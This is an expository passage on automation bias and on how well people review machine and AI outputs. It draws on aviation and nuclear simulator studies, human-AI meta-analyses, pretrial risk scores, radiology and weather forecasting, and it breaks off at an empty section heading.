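Automation bias, or too much trust in a machine's advice or in its lack of alerts, leads to two kinds of error. In an *omission error*, a person misses a problem because the machine raised no alert. For example, a forecaster overlooks a thermometer that already reads 0 °C because the software didn't flag that town for frost. In a *commission error*, a person follows a wrong recommendation. For example, the software recommends cancelling a frost warning because of cloud, and the forecaster cancels it although the satellite image shows a clear sky.

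In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared people's errors on a simulated flight task with and without a computer that monitored the aircraft's systems and recommended decisions. According to Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), the participants were 80 student volunteers, half of whom had the aid. The aid was very reliable but not perfect. The students who relied on their instruments alone did better, and Aviation Today reports that their response rates were far higher.

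This result is surprising because people can always ignore an aid, so in principle having one should never make them perform worse. The students probably did worse because they used the aid instead of the instruments.

This doesn't mean that a control room should remove its aids. The students could do the task well unaided, so the aid had little room to improve their performance. Organisations usually install automation where it does better than an unaided person or saves a lot of work, so they would have to weigh any omission and commission errors against that benefit.

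The two kinds of error also match a reviewer's two possible positions. A forecaster on the loop mainly risks omission errors, because the figure goes out unless something catches their attention. A forecaster in the loop has to look at a proposed figure before it goes out, and the main danger is agreeing with it too easily. Moving a person from one position to the other may therefore change the type of error more than the number of errors.

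### Taking over after the automation fails

When a machine fails, someone has to notice and then do its work. In a 1995 experiment, *The out-of-the-loop performance problem and level of control in automation*, Endsley and Kiris tested how this recovery is affected by *situation awareness*, a person's knowledge of what is happening in a system and what will probably happen next. Participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that reasons from stored rules, until it failed. How much control they had over the decisions before the failure depended on the condition.

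People with low awareness took longer to decide after the failure. How much control they had kept strongly affected how much awareness they lost. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people were receiving answers instead of working them out. For example, if the software in a forecast office goes down, a forecaster who has worked out that the town will freeze because the cloud is clearing can carry on, but one who has been approving figures knows only that the last one was −1 °C.

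A later experiment by Endsley and Kaber, *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), complicates this. Thirty people controlled a changing simulated process at various levels of automation. This time, people had better awareness at higher levels of automation, and they reported a heavier workload. The level of automation had almost no relation to how well they recovered when the automation failed. Awareness may therefore depend on which part of the task the machine takes over and how much effort it takes to work with it.

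One experiment on simulated weapons compared manual control with partial and full automation. With partial automation, the computer located and identified the target, and the pilot made the final decision to release the weapon. With full automation, the pilot no longer made that decision. *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014) reports that tracking errors were higher under manual control than with either kind of automation, but that pilots responded faster on a monitoring task with partial automation than with full automation. The paper therefore recommends leaving weapon release to the pilot on performance grounds, apart from any moral reason to do so.

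### Eighteen studies combined

The 2014 analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, the source of the lumberjack effect, combined 18 experiments like these, each comparing at least two degrees of automation. Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so the analysis used only the order of the conditions. Within each study, Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions from least to most automated and again by how well people did, treating differences that were not statistically significant as ties.

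They then calculated *Kendall's tau*, a correlation between rankings that runs from −1 to +1. They counted the pairs of conditions in which the more automated one did better, subtracted the pairs in which it did worse, and divided by the total number of pairs, with an adjustment for ties. If a study has three degrees of automation and performance improves significantly at each step, tau is +1. If performance is significantly better only at the highest degree, two of the three pairs favor more automation and one is tied, so tau is 0.82.

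| As automation increased | Studies | Went up | No clear change | Went down | Average tau |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation worked | 16 | 12 | 3 | 1 | +0.51 |
| Performance after it broke down | 9 | 1 | 3 | 5 | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | 2 | 4 | 5 | −0.29 |
| Workload that people reported | 12 | 2 | 4 | 6 | −0.24 |

The benefit in routine work is the best supported of these results. The loss after a breakdown is less consistent, and the loss of awareness was barely significant in a one-sided test.

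The sharpest loss seemed to come when the machine went from analysing information to choosing the action. In six studies that included this change, the average tau was +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a breakdown. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people who choose an action themselves understand the situation better, and can use that understanding if the machine stops. They advise designers who are seriously worried about recovery to keep people involved in choosing actions and carrying them out. For the frost forecast, that would mean letting software gather and analyse the data while a forecaster chose the figure.

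The evidence for the −0.90 is weaker than the count of six studies suggests. Only two of the six measured performance after a breakdown, and the same three researchers ran both. Two of those researchers also worked on the 2014 analysis. The two studies give good reason to suspect a boundary, but they can't establish where it lies in other kinds of work.

Tau also ignores the size of an effect. A study in which people recovered two seconds later counts as much as one in which they lost control of the process. An office deciding whether to automate its frost warnings would need to know how many frosts it would miss after a breakdown and how many it would catch the rest of the time, and it can't get those numbers from the average correlations. The correlations are still evidence against the popular advice to choose a medium level of automation, because the analysis found no level below which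 more automation was free of risk.

### Licensed crews in a nuclear simulator

Laboratory tasks are simple enough for a student to learn in a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, looked for the same pattern among licensed nuclear operators in a full plant simulator. The crews carried out realistic procedures by hand or with one of three degrees of computer support. Their situation awareness rose with more support, but their workload did not fall, and they were no worse at handling a failure.

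The rise in awareness is the most direct contradiction of the lumberjack effect, but Wickens and colleagues dispute how the experiment measured awareness. The crews had judged how important various plant readings were. Wickens and colleagues argue that an operator may know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They think the questions partly tested general knowledge of the plant, and that what matters in a failure is how well the crew follows readings as they change. The objection is strong because a crew could do well on such questions after losing track of the plant.

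The small number of crews is a weaker objection to the rise in awareness, which was large enough to detect anyway, than to the experiment's failure to find other effects. Suppose greater automation delays a crew's response to a fault by 30 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 60 seconds between crews. An experiment that tested eight crews at both levels of automation would detect the delay less than a quarter of the time, so finding no effect wouldn't rule out a delay that matters to an operator.

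In *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning answered each criticism and did not soften their conclusion. They still warn designers that evidence for the effect in complex work is lacking. The warning is reasonable, but it is a weaker claim than saying the effect is absent.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as an automation failure. In the simulator, a valve failed while the support software kept working, and Wickens and colleagues point out that working software might well help a crew manage a faulty valve. Skraaning and Jamieson argue in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024) that definitions can be too narrow as well as too broad. Most experiments switch the automation off or make it err for no visible reason. In several aviation accidents, by contrast, the automation worked as designed but acted on false sensor readings.

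Forecasters often face this second kind of failure. A weather model that starts with a front in the wrong place can produce a badly wrong forecast even when its software is working properly. Experiments rarely include such cases. Kanaan and Donmez reviewed 164 studies of automated driving and found only two in which the failure came from the wider system.

The nuclear experiment is fairly good evidence that computer support need not make trained crews worse at dealing with a fault in the plant.

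### Time pressure, volume and rare errors

People who supervise AI systems often have to approve many outputs, most of which are correct. In the grading workshops described earlier, Faas and colleagues observed how people choose to do this. The organisers gave four groups of three people a sample solution to compare with the points that OpenAI's o4-mini model had awarded, and told them that examination rules required a person to check the grading.

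Instead of checking every answer, which had frustrated many of them, participants preferred approaches such as learning the AI's strengths and weaknesses to find points it had awarded wrongly, or concentrating on borderline cases. Some preferred answers that were easy and enjoyable to grade, though these are probably not where the errors are. The workshops were meant to help design better interfaces, so they compared how people experienced these approaches and did not establish which one catches the most errors.

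The choice of which cases to check can affect how many errors a reviewer finds. Suppose that four of the 82 gradings are wrong and that a proper check takes one minute. A reviewer with 20 minutes can check 20 answers, and will find about one of the four errors if they pick the answers at random. If half of the errors are among the 20 most borderline answers, checking those will find two. A reviewer who spends 15 seconds on each answer can cover all 82, but may find fewer errors than with either of the other methods if most mistakes take longer than that to recognise.

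Rare errors are difficult to study as well as to catch. A researcher needs roughly 100 errors to estimate, within about ten percentage points, what share of them reviewers catch. Collecting that many takes about 10,000 outputs if the machine is wrong 1% of the time, and about a million if it is wrong once in 10,000. Experimenters therefore usually make the automation fail several times in one session.

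When an experiment makes the automation fail several times in a session, people often miss the first failure and do better on later ones, because they now know that the machine can fail. Their average over the whole session will then overstate how well they would do with a machine that fails once a year. Giving each participant a single failure avoids this problem, but every observation then requires another person, and with 40 participants the estimated detection rate could be off by 15 percentage points either way.

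Car drivers are now the largest group of people who supervise automation for long periods in which little happens. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes mixed results from earlier research on them. Some studies found that partial automation led to an unsuitable level of mental workload, while others found about the same workload as in manual driving. Some also recorded a marked increase in glances away from the road. Since results differ this much for one familiar task, it would be unwise to assume that a detection rate measured in a flight simulator applies to, say, a programmer approving an AI agent's commands.

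### What students can show about experts

Experiments with students are a good way to identify causes. Parasuraman and colleagues could change the reliability of the software and nothing else, which no forecast office could do. They showed that a competing task can stop people from noticing failures they are able to see, and there is no obvious reason why experts would be exempt. But we can't infer from this how often experts miss failures in practice, since they have different tasks and training, and more to lose.

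There is very little direct evidence on how experts recover when automation fails. Jamieson and Skraaning singled out four studies from the 2014 analysis that did not use students. One tested military personnel on a task outside their expertise, and another gave active-duty personnel a futuristic scenario that only partly matched their knowledge. A third tested airline pilots, and the fourth tested air traffic controllers. Only the study of controllers measured performance after a breakdown, and it found no relation between that performance and the degree of automation. Onnasch and colleagues reported that participants' expertise made no difference to the overall pattern, but with so few studies they could hardly have detected a difference.

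Experience does not reliably protect people from automation bias. Dratsch and colleagues found in 2023 that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, and that less experienced radiologists were more likely to follow the suggestions. Mosier and colleagues found the opposite pattern among pilots, with more experienced pilots more prone to omission errors. Pilots may learn to depend on alerts after many flights on which the alerts worked, though experienced pilots may also differ from others in many other ways.

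Experimenters usually make the automation fail at random, which may be the largest difference between the laboratory and the workplace. Participants can learn how often it fails but not when, so they can catch the failures only by checking everything. Failures at work tend to have causes that a person can learn. Forecasters know that the National Blend of Models can go wrong in the first heat wave of the year, and can check it more carefully that week. Experiments with random failures give people no chance to use such knowledge, and so probably underestimate how well they can watch automation at work.

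Knowledge of a machine's errors applies to that particular machine, however, so a forecaster has to build it up again when the machine changes. In 2025, some hurricane specialists with many years of practice were using DeepMind's model for the first time, and had only that season to learn when it was likely to be wrong.

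## Experiments on whether people improve a machine's answers

A hurricane specialist who starts from DeepMind's forecast track already has a good answer and tries to improve it. Many experiments have given people the same job with simpler problems. The most informative ones score the person alone, the machine alone, and the two together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) describes an experiment in which people classified hotel reviews as real or fake and identified birds in photographs. An AI advised them and was right 73% of the time on both tasks.

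| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

On hotel reviews, the AI alone got 27 in 100 wrong, while people working with it got 31 wrong, so the people spoiled four more answers than they corrected. Their accuracy was still 14 points higher than it was without the AI's help. A study that left out the AI's own score would therefore have reported a success, and a website might have hired reviewers because of it. On birds, people corrected 17 more answers than they spoiled.

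If a person working with a machine does better than the person alone, the machine is helping the person. When the purpose of review is accuracy, the two together must also do better than the machine alone. When law or ethics requires a person to decide, the right comparison is still with the person alone, because letting the machine decide by itself is not an option.

### The average of 106 experiments

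Vaccaro and colleagues set their rules in advance and searched three databases for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Of the 5,126 papers they found, 74 reported all three scores with enough detail to compare them. Those papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many of the experiments had several conditions or measures.

The effect sizes are in *Hedges' g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. If test scores typically vary by 10 points, a g of −0.23 means a loss of 2.3 points.

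| The pair compared with | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The person alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| The better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The better of the two, when choosing between set options | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| The better of the two, when creating content | +0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| The better of the two, when the person was stronger | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |
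| The better of the two, when the AI was stronger | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

On average, people did better with the AI's help, but using whichever of the two was better on its own would have been more accurate. About 85% of the effects came from tasks where people chose between set options, as most reviewers of automated decisions do. Only 34 came from creating content such as text or images, so the gain on those tasks could be due to chance, although the difference between the two kinds of task probably isn't.

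The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better at the task. In more than 95% of cases, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the machine, which would fit the results for birds and hotel reviews. If so, reviewers are least useful in offices where the machine outperforms them, which are also the offices with the most reason to automate.

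"The better of the two" is a demanding standard because it assumes that an organisation knows in advance whether the person or the machine is better. Hurricane specialists didn't know this about DeepMind's model in the spring of 2025. When two scores are similar, chance also inflates the higher one, as it does the score of the top-ranked hurricane model. This could hide a small benefit where person and machine are about equal, but it can't explain much of the loss where the AI was clearly ahead.

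The average is a poor guide to any particular workplace, because nearly all the variation in results comes from real differences between experiments. Most experiments also used a single measure of accuracy. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a person who lowers average accuracy might still be worth having if they prevent rare but very harmful errors.

Designers often try to improve review by showing the AI's confidence or explaining its answer, but neither made a significant difference. Dividing the task between the person and the AI looks more promising, though only three experiments assigned the parts in advance. Their average was +0.22, but there were far too few results to rule out chance.

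### Whether generative AI has changed the result

Those experiments are now old, and most tested systems that only classified or predicted. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI, using AI agents to search for papers, read them and extract the data. The October 2026 results cover 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. People with AI again did better than people alone (+0.53), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (−0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

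Only 171 of the 1,955 effects, about 9%, come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so an employer can't learn from most research on working with generative AI whether an employee improves the AI's work. The 171 effects come from 54 experiments, and when Vaccaro and colleagues left out eight with unusual results, the loss shrank to −0.20 but remained significant.

Experiments that divided the labour again had better results than those that didn't. This time, experiments that provided explanations also showed larger gains over the person alone. Both findings are tentative, because experiments that divided the labour may have differed in other ways, and the analysis tested many features of the experiments without correcting for the number of tests.

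The agents could also have misread some papers. A second AI model, from a different company, checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. It agreed with 90% of the decisions on abstracts and 83% of those on full papers, and found no wrong figures in the extracted data. Publication delay is probably a larger limitation. The analysis includes only peer-reviewed work, so many of the experiments must have used models well behind those available in October 2026. Newer models will be stronger than the person on more tasks, and the 2024 analysis found losses on such tasks.

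### Predicting who will return to court

American courts use risk scores to help decide whether to release a defendant before trial. *Disparate Interactions* (Green and Chen, 2019) tested whether people could improve on such a score, in an experiment with 554 members of the public. Each participant read short profiles of 25 real defendants and estimated the chance that each one, if released, would be arrested again or miss a court date. Some participants also saw the estimate of an algorithm that Green and Chen had trained on past cases. All the defendants had been released, so the outcomes were known.

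Each estimate earned a score of

1 − (estimate − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms of release and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 30% scores 0.91 for a defendant who complied and 0.51 for one who didn't.

| | People alone | People with the algorithm | Algorithm alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.756 | 0.786 | 0.807 |
| False positive rate | 17.7% | 14.8% | 10.1% |

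The algorithm's advice closed about 59% of the gap between people and the algorithm. Participants changed its estimate in 59% of cases, and on average their changes made the estimate worse. Only 24% of those who saw the advice scored higher than the algorithm on the same defendants. More confident participants tended to do slightly worse, and participants' opinions of the algorithm's accuracy were unrelated to how accurate it had been on their cases.

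Participants also changed the algorithm's estimates unevenly, raising them for 30% of black defendants and 22% of white ones. Race itself didn't explain this difference once Green and Chen took other facts into account. Participants were reacting to prior arrests and convictions, which were more common among the black defendants and which the algorithm had already counted. However, race did directly affect how far people followed the algorithm when its estimate was higher than an unaided person's.

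The profiles contained the five facts that the algorithm used, plus race and gender, so participants had almost no useful information that the algorithm lacked. The experiment is therefore a fair test of whether people can improve a score by reconsidering the same facts, but a poor test of a judge who has heard the defendant speak, since that judge has more information and might do better.

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen then compared several ways of presenting the advice. They had 1,156 people predict defendants' behaviour and 732 predict whether borrowers would repay loans. Across both tasks, people did best when they made their own estimate first, then saw the algorithm's and estimated again. This supports having forecasters write down a figure before they look at the model's.

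Even so, all the participants' predictions about defendants, including those made without the algorithm's advice, scored 0.768 on average, while the algorithm scored 0.803. In that sample, 32.3% of defendants broke the terms of release, so someone who answered "30%" every time would have scored about 0.781. That person would have beaten the average participant, much as the crude rule beat the forecaster in Winnipeg, but would be useless to a court, which has to tell defendants apart.

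*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a response to the 2024 meta-analysis, attributes its results to experiments that give participants too little help to learn how to adapt their work with the AI. Green and Chen's results are partial evidence against this explanation. One group learned the true outcome after every prediction, and it was the only group with the algorithm that didn't reliably beat people working alone. But 40 cases may be too few to learn from. If a defendant with an estimated 30% risk returns to court, that is hardly evidence for or against the estimate. A forecaster who sees thousands of temperatures a year has a much better chance of learning when to disagree with the computer.

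### Radiologists with more information

Professionals who have information that the machine lacks ought to do better. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 227 radiologists, who read chest X-rays with four sets of information: the image alone, the image with an AI's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The AI had learned from X-rays only. The averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists served as the correct answer, because many of the medical conditions involved have no definitive test.

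The clinical history brought the radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' opinion. Seeing the AI's probabilities did not significantly improve their estimates on average, although the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The radiologists did use the probabilities, and their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's when they could see them. The AI made radiologists more accurate when they were unsure and less accurate when they were confident. It also helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and hurt when it was uncertain.

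Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's assessment too little weight relative to their own, and they treated the two assessments as independent although both came partly from the same image.

An invented case shows how the second mistake does harm. Suppose a condition is as likely as not before anyone looks at the X-ray. A shadow on the image raises the odds to 4 to 1 in favour, and the patient's history divides them by ten. The odds are then 0.4 to 1, a probability of 29%, and the radiologist rightly decides against treatment. Now the AI reads the same shadow correctly and reports 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. The radiologist has already counted that shadow, but one who treats the report as fresh evidence multiplies the odds by 4 again, reaches 62% and wrongly recommends treatment.

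If the radiologist also distrusts the AI and gives its evidence half weight, the odds rise only by a factor of 2 (the square root of 4), and the probability is 44%. One mistake partly cancels the other, so training that persuades radiologists to trust the AI more, without teaching them about the overlap, could make them less accurate.

Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a random patient with the condition than to one without it. The AI scored 0.85, and an ideal combination of the AI with a radiologist who knew the history scored 0.88, so perfect reviewers could have improved on the AI, but only slightly. The specialists who set the standard had also read the histories, which may slightly overstate the histories' value. The AI dates from 2019, and a current one might leave less for the radiologist to add, or might read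 the histories itself. With the radiologists as they were, Agarwal and colleagues calculate that most cases should go to either the AI or a radiologist alone.

### The same reviewer with a weak and a strong machine

People seem to underweight AI advice in other settings too. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) reports the same tendency in an experiment where the AI gave qualitative recommendations instead of probabilities. In *AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust*, Kong, Lyu and colleagues (2026) estimated its size from data on 643 people who answered multiple-choice questions with help from a language model, either GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. The help raised accuracy by 21 points, but people gave the AI's information only about 0.285 of the ideal weight. They behaved nearly the same way with both models.

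Their mathematical model shows why this matters. Convert each accuracy into a *z* value, the point on a standard bell curve with that share of the curve below it, so that 70% becomes 0.52 and 90% becomes 1.28. If the person and the machine have independent evidence and the person gives the machine's evidence a share *w* of its ideal weight, the pair's z value is

(z_person² + w × z_machine²) / √(z_person² + w² × z_machine²).

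For a person who is right 70% of the time alone, this gives:

| Machine alone | Together, ideal weight (w = 1) | Together, w = 0.285 |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 72% | 71% |
| 75% | 80% | 77% |
| 90% | 92% | 88% |

With the ideal weight, the pair always does better than either member alone. With the lower weight, the same person improves the 75% machine's answers but makes the 90% machine's answers worse, and the switch comes at a machine accuracy of about 79%. People who stay close to their own opinion do little harm when they are the better judge, but a lot when the machine is. This offers a simpler explanation for the pattern in the 2024 meta-analysis than a difference in how well people judge when to trust the machine.

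The data fit this account. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than people using it, while people using Llama-3.1-8b were about as accurate as that model alone. In a simulation, correcting people's trust added about 2.6 points with GPT-4o and almost nothing with Llama-3.1-8b. Kong and colleagues could not estimate well how far people allowed for overlapping evidence, so the radiologists' results are still the better evidence on that mistake. Both language models are old, and a stronger one would move further past the turning point unless people gave it more weight.

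### Algorithm aversion and a token power to edit

People sometimes give a machine too little weight because they have seen it make a mistake. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between a statistical algorithm's forecasts and a human's. Those who had watched the algorithm perform were less willing to use it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in an algorithm faster than in a person who made the same mistake. The researchers call this reluctance *algorithm aversion*.

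People's tendency to overrule a machine's forecasts seems to contradict the experiments in which people trusted automation so much that they stopped checking it, but the tasks were different. A busy operator monitoring an aircraft's systems saves effort by relying on the machine, whereas someone making a forecast already has an opinion and compares the machine's answer with it. A forecaster covering 20 towns can show both tendencies in one shift, by overruling the model on the town they know best and leaving its forecasts for the other 19 unread.

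When people are free to refuse an algorithm, aversion to it can make their forecasts less accurate. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2016), Dietvorst and colleagues paid people for accurate forecasts and let them use either their own forecasts or those of an imperfect algorithm. Many more people chose the algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, and they forecast more accurately as a result. How much they were allowed to change the forecasts made little difference to their choice, so they seem to have wanted some control rather than a lot of it.

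The improvement came from more people accepting the algorithm, which doesn't show that their edits were any good. Suppose forecasters miss by 10 points on average when they work alone and the algorithm misses by 7. If 30% of them use the algorithm, the average error is 9.1. If letting them make small edits persuades 70% to use it, the average error falls to about 8.1, even if the edits raise the algorithm's error to 7.3. An organisation that could simply publish the algorithm's forecast would have an average error of 7 and no reason to allow edits.

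Letting staff make small edits therefore makes sense when they might otherwise ignore a good tool. It does little for an office where the automatic forecast already goes out by default. It is also a poor safeguard, since a forecaster who may change a temperature by no more than one degree can't correct an error of 12. The limit protects the forecast from large bad changes, but it also prevents the large corrections that might matter most, so a manager who calls this human oversight is claiming too much.

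### Forecasts of world events

Questions about world events, such as whether a government will fall by June, also have answers that everyone can eventually check. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested an AI system that searched the news before estimating a probability. On average, the system was nearly as accurate as the combined forecast of the crowd on competitive forecasting sites. A weighted average of the two forecasts, with most of the weight on the crowd's, was slightly more accurate than the crowd's alone. The system compared best with the crowd on questions where the crowd was unsure.

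In the same year, expert forecasters beat the best language model on ForecastBench, which uses only questions about the future so that models can't have learned the answers in training. Models have improved a lot since then, so neither result shows whether people still make the best AI forecasts more accurate. People probably help most when they know something the model can't look up, as a diplomat might about private talks. When both rely on the same published news, their errors are likely to be closely correlated, and the best weight for a less accurate person's forecast could be close to zero.

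## Forecasters, planners and doctors observed at work

An experiment usually lasts an hour or two, which is too short for people to lose a skill or settle into a routine with a machine. Records from ordinary work cover months or years, although many other things change in that time. Weather forecasters have one of the longest records, and one forecaster predicted early on that relying on computer guidance would slowly make their forecasts worse.

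### Snellman's "meteorological cancer"

Leonard Snellman ran the scientific services division of the National Weather Service's Western Region. *Operational Forecasting Using Automated Guidance* (Snellman, 1977) described a forecaster who comes to work, accepts the computer's forecast, puts it into words and goes home without using any knowledge of meteorology. Snellman said many forecasters already worked this way, and called the practice "meteorological cancer" because it was slowly becoming more common.

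In *Man-Machine Mix in Applied Weather Forecasting in the 1970's* (1969), he expected local forecasters to gradually stop evaluating the national centre's predictions, and to accept them and adapt them to local users' needs. He thought properly trained people would find this work challenging and rewarding. But by 1977 he was complaining that forecasters were becoming communicators instead of meteorologists.

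Snellman put some of the blame on managers. Forecasters were usually criticised when they departed from the guidance and were wrong, but seldom praised when they departed from it and were right. Some managers also wanted to limit forecasters to the first few hours of the forecast and leave the rest to the computer. Snellman compared this to expecting an athlete to do well in an important game without practising, which is close to Bosart's argument in 2003. Snellman predicted that the quality of the final forecast would fall significantly if forecasters lost much of their role or nobody kept them motivated.

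Snellman's evidence that it was already falling was weak. The national centre's charts had stopped improving after 1969, and Chicago's scores had dipped for six years before recovering. He admitted that both had other possible explanations, and joked that his own departure from the Chicago office in 1951 could also explain its improvement after that year.

Snellman had better evidence that the problem was reversible. In December 1975 his region began calculating each week how far each office had improved on the computer's rain probabilities, and ranked the offices. The forecasters' lead over the computer had been shrinking for about three years. In the first winter of the rankings it grew again, and the forecasters issued the best rain probabilities in the region's history. One winter without a comparison group isn't enough to show that the rankings caused this. San Francisco, which came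 top, also had satellite film loops running continuously, and Snellman gave these some of the credit. But skill that people have lost is unlikely to return within a few months, so the earlier decline was probably at least partly due to a lack of effort.

Snellman was right that forecasters would rely more on guidance. *The Future of Humans* reports that this reliance became especially clear in the late 1990s, when forecasters began using model output to fill in their forecast maps. The National Blend of Models has since increased that reliance.

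Accuracy did not fall as he had predicted. But Stern (2007), in *The future role of humans in the weather forecasting process*, notes that forecasters were finding it harder to improve on the guidance. This doesn't prove that they had lost skill. Snellman had noticed in 1969 that the national centre's forecasters improved less on the computer's charts as the charts got better. Their lead would shrink even if they stayed as good as before. It would shrink faster if they were also getting worse, but nobody knows how fast it would have shrunk if their skill had not changed. To find out, someone would have to test forecasters without the guidance and compare the results with similar tests from years before.

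### How forecasters decide whether to trust a model

Wirz, Demuth and colleagues interviewed 29 forecasters between October 2021 and July 2023 for *National Weather Service (NWS) Forecasters' Perceptions of AI/ML and Its Use* (2024). None of them opposed using AI, though Wirz and colleagues point out that opponents may have declined the interview or kept their views to themselves. Some feared that AI would replace them. Others looked forward to spending less time on guidance and more with people who use the forecast, such as the Coast Guard, and one expected forecasters to become "translators of science". Snellman had seen this kind of change as a symptom of decline.

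The interviewers asked each forecaster to assess an experimental product, and in 12 of the interviews they didn't mention until the end that it used AI. None of the 12 said that finding this out lowered their opinion of the product. Several cared mainly about how accurate it was and whether it helped with a difficult part of the job. They worried that AI models might miss rare extremes and that colleagues might rely on a model in conditions it had not been trained for. One said that, for extremes, they would trust a physics-based model over an AI model trained on only one example in that county.

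Several forecasters also believed that AI models keep learning from their mistakes. Most models don't, because developers usually train them once and may retrain them from time to time. A forecaster with this misunderstanding might stop watching for an error they saw last month, assuming the model had corrected itself.

*Exploring NWS Forecasters’ Assessment of AI Guidance Trustworthiness* (Cains, Wirz and colleagues, 2024) looked more closely at the first 16 of these interviews. The interviewers showed each forecaster a short description of an AI product that predicted either severe hail or the type of storm, and asked them to rate its trustworthiness from 0 to 10. Three gave no rating because they felt they knew too little. The forecasters then read about the product's training data, developers and past accuracy, among other things, and the interviewers asked for a rating again. The first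 ratings ranged from 2 to 8 and the second from 3.5 to 9. Information about past accuracy raised the trust of 14 of the 16.

Reading was not enough for most of the forecasters, however. One raised their rating from 2 to 8 but still wanted personal experience with the product before trusting it further. Another said that using it once or twice would make no difference and that it would take multiple cases. They also wanted to know, before a new tool came into use, when it tends to fail. One said that experienced forecasters build up a mental library of which models do best in which weather patterns. This knowledge would help them decide which outputs to check, but it takes a long time to build and loses some value whenever the models change.

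The forecasters also judged a product by whether its output matched their own understanding of how storms develop. This is a good way to catch nonsense, but a forecaster who trusts a model only when it agrees with them can't learn much from it, because the model is most useful when the forecaster is wrong. The interviews recorded what forecasters said about unfamiliar products, so they can't show how often forecasters do this in practice.

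People can also prefer a forecast because it looks right. McGovern's *Understanding and Evaluating Trust in AI Forecasts* describes a spring 2024 test in which forecasters and researchers compared seven-day-ahead forecasts from three AI models and the physics-based GFS. They rated the GFS best on 11 of 20 days, more often than it ranked best on objective scores. They probably favored it because its maps had more realistic detail, which does not guarantee accuracy.

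### The Pittsburgh tornadoes of May 2024

Forecasters at the National Weather Service office in Pittsburgh dismissed a tornado forecast from an AI model in May 2024, Oliver Morrison reported in Pittsburgh's Public Source in 2026. The model, Nadocast, gave a 3% to 5% chance of tornadoes southwest of the city in two days' time, hundreds of times the average risk, and the chance seemed to rise as the day approached. The forecasters examined the underlying weather data, found nothing worrying and concluded that the model was wrong. Three tornadoes were confirmed on 11 May. Six days later the model again showed a small chance, and there were six more. Matthew Kramar, the office's science and operations officer, thinks in hindsight that the office should probably have issued some kind of alert the second time.

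Two successes can easily make a model look better than it is, because people remember the days with tornadoes and forget the days when the model gave a 4% chance and there were none. If the model put the chance at 4% on each of these days and the forecasters put it at 0.1%, each day with tornadoes is 40 times as likely if the model is right, so two such days favour the model by 1,600 to 1. Each day without tornadoes counts slightly against it, by a factor of about 0.96. If the model had issued this forecast on 50 days, two of them with tornadoes, the evidence would still favour it by about 240 to 1. With the same two tornado days out of 200, the evidence would be roughly even. The office would therefore need to count the days without tornadoes before deciding how far to trust the model.

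A 4% chance is also hard to act on. It may justify extra staff or a line in the public forecast, but not telling people to take shelter. In June 2026 the singer Morgan Wallen cancelled a concert in Pittsburgh because of the threat of severe weather. Six tornadoes touched down that day, but all were south of the city and ended hours before the concert was due to start. An AI model had predicted storms near Pittsburgh a week in advance, but not precisely enough to show whether the concert would be safe.

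Kramar now completes his own analysis before looking at the AI map. If the two agree, he is more confident in his reasoning, and if they don't, he asks himself why.

The order matters because agreement is informative only if the forecaster could have disagreed. Suppose a forecaster and a model each predict whether there will be severe storms, each is right on 80% of days, and their errors are unrelated. They will agree on 68% of days, and on those days they will be right 94% of the time. If the forecaster instead looks at the model first and, without realising it, adopts its answer on half of all days, the two will agree on 84% of days but be right on only 86% of those. The forecaster will also disagree with the model on only 40% of the days when it is wrong, instead of 80%. In practice the gain from working separately is smaller, because a forecaster and a model use many of the same observations.

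Green and Chen's participants also did best when they made their own estimate before seeing the algorithm's. Making an estimate first also gives forecasters the daily practice that Snellman wanted. But it takes time, and several of the forecasters whom Cains and colleagues interviewed said they already had more information than they could look at.

In May 2024, the forecasters examined the data for themselves and used their conclusion to dismiss the model, so doing the analysis first would not have been enough. Kramar now treats a disagreement as a reason to look again, which seems to have helped. Conditions looked very similar on 29 April 2026, and he says the office understood the AI models better by then and was prepared.

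### The New York snowstorm of March 2017

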